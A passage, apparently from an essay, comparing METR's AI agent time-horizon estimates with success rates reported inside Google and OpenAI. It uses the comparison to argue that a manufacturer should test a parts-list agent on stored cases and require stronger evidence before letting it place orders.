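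Naam goes further, arguing that the benchmark badly overstates what agents can do in practice. From company data, he calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By his estimate, the values extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of that gap comes from how people were timed, since a company's specialists are faster than METR's testers. But OpenAI's results also vary widely by type of work, from 79% success in monitoring training runs to 25% in writing code for the systems that serve its models.

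That variation matters more to a manufacturer than the dispute over the average. A time horizon combines many different tasks, while the parts-list agent does one task repeatedly. The agent might succeed 99.9% of the time or fail whenever a customer merges two cells, and nobody could infer either result from METR's chart. Faster progress justifies testing new models more often, using stored cases instead of waiting two years for live ones, but it does little to justify removing a limit before that test.

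Some limits are also riskier to relax than others. If a new model passes the stored cases, the firm can let it work on longer lists or run for more steps, because an engineer still sees the result. Permission to place orders needs much stronger evidence. At 60 revisions a week, an error rate of 0.1% means about three wrong comparisons a year, and one of them could put the wrong capacitor on 5,000 boards.
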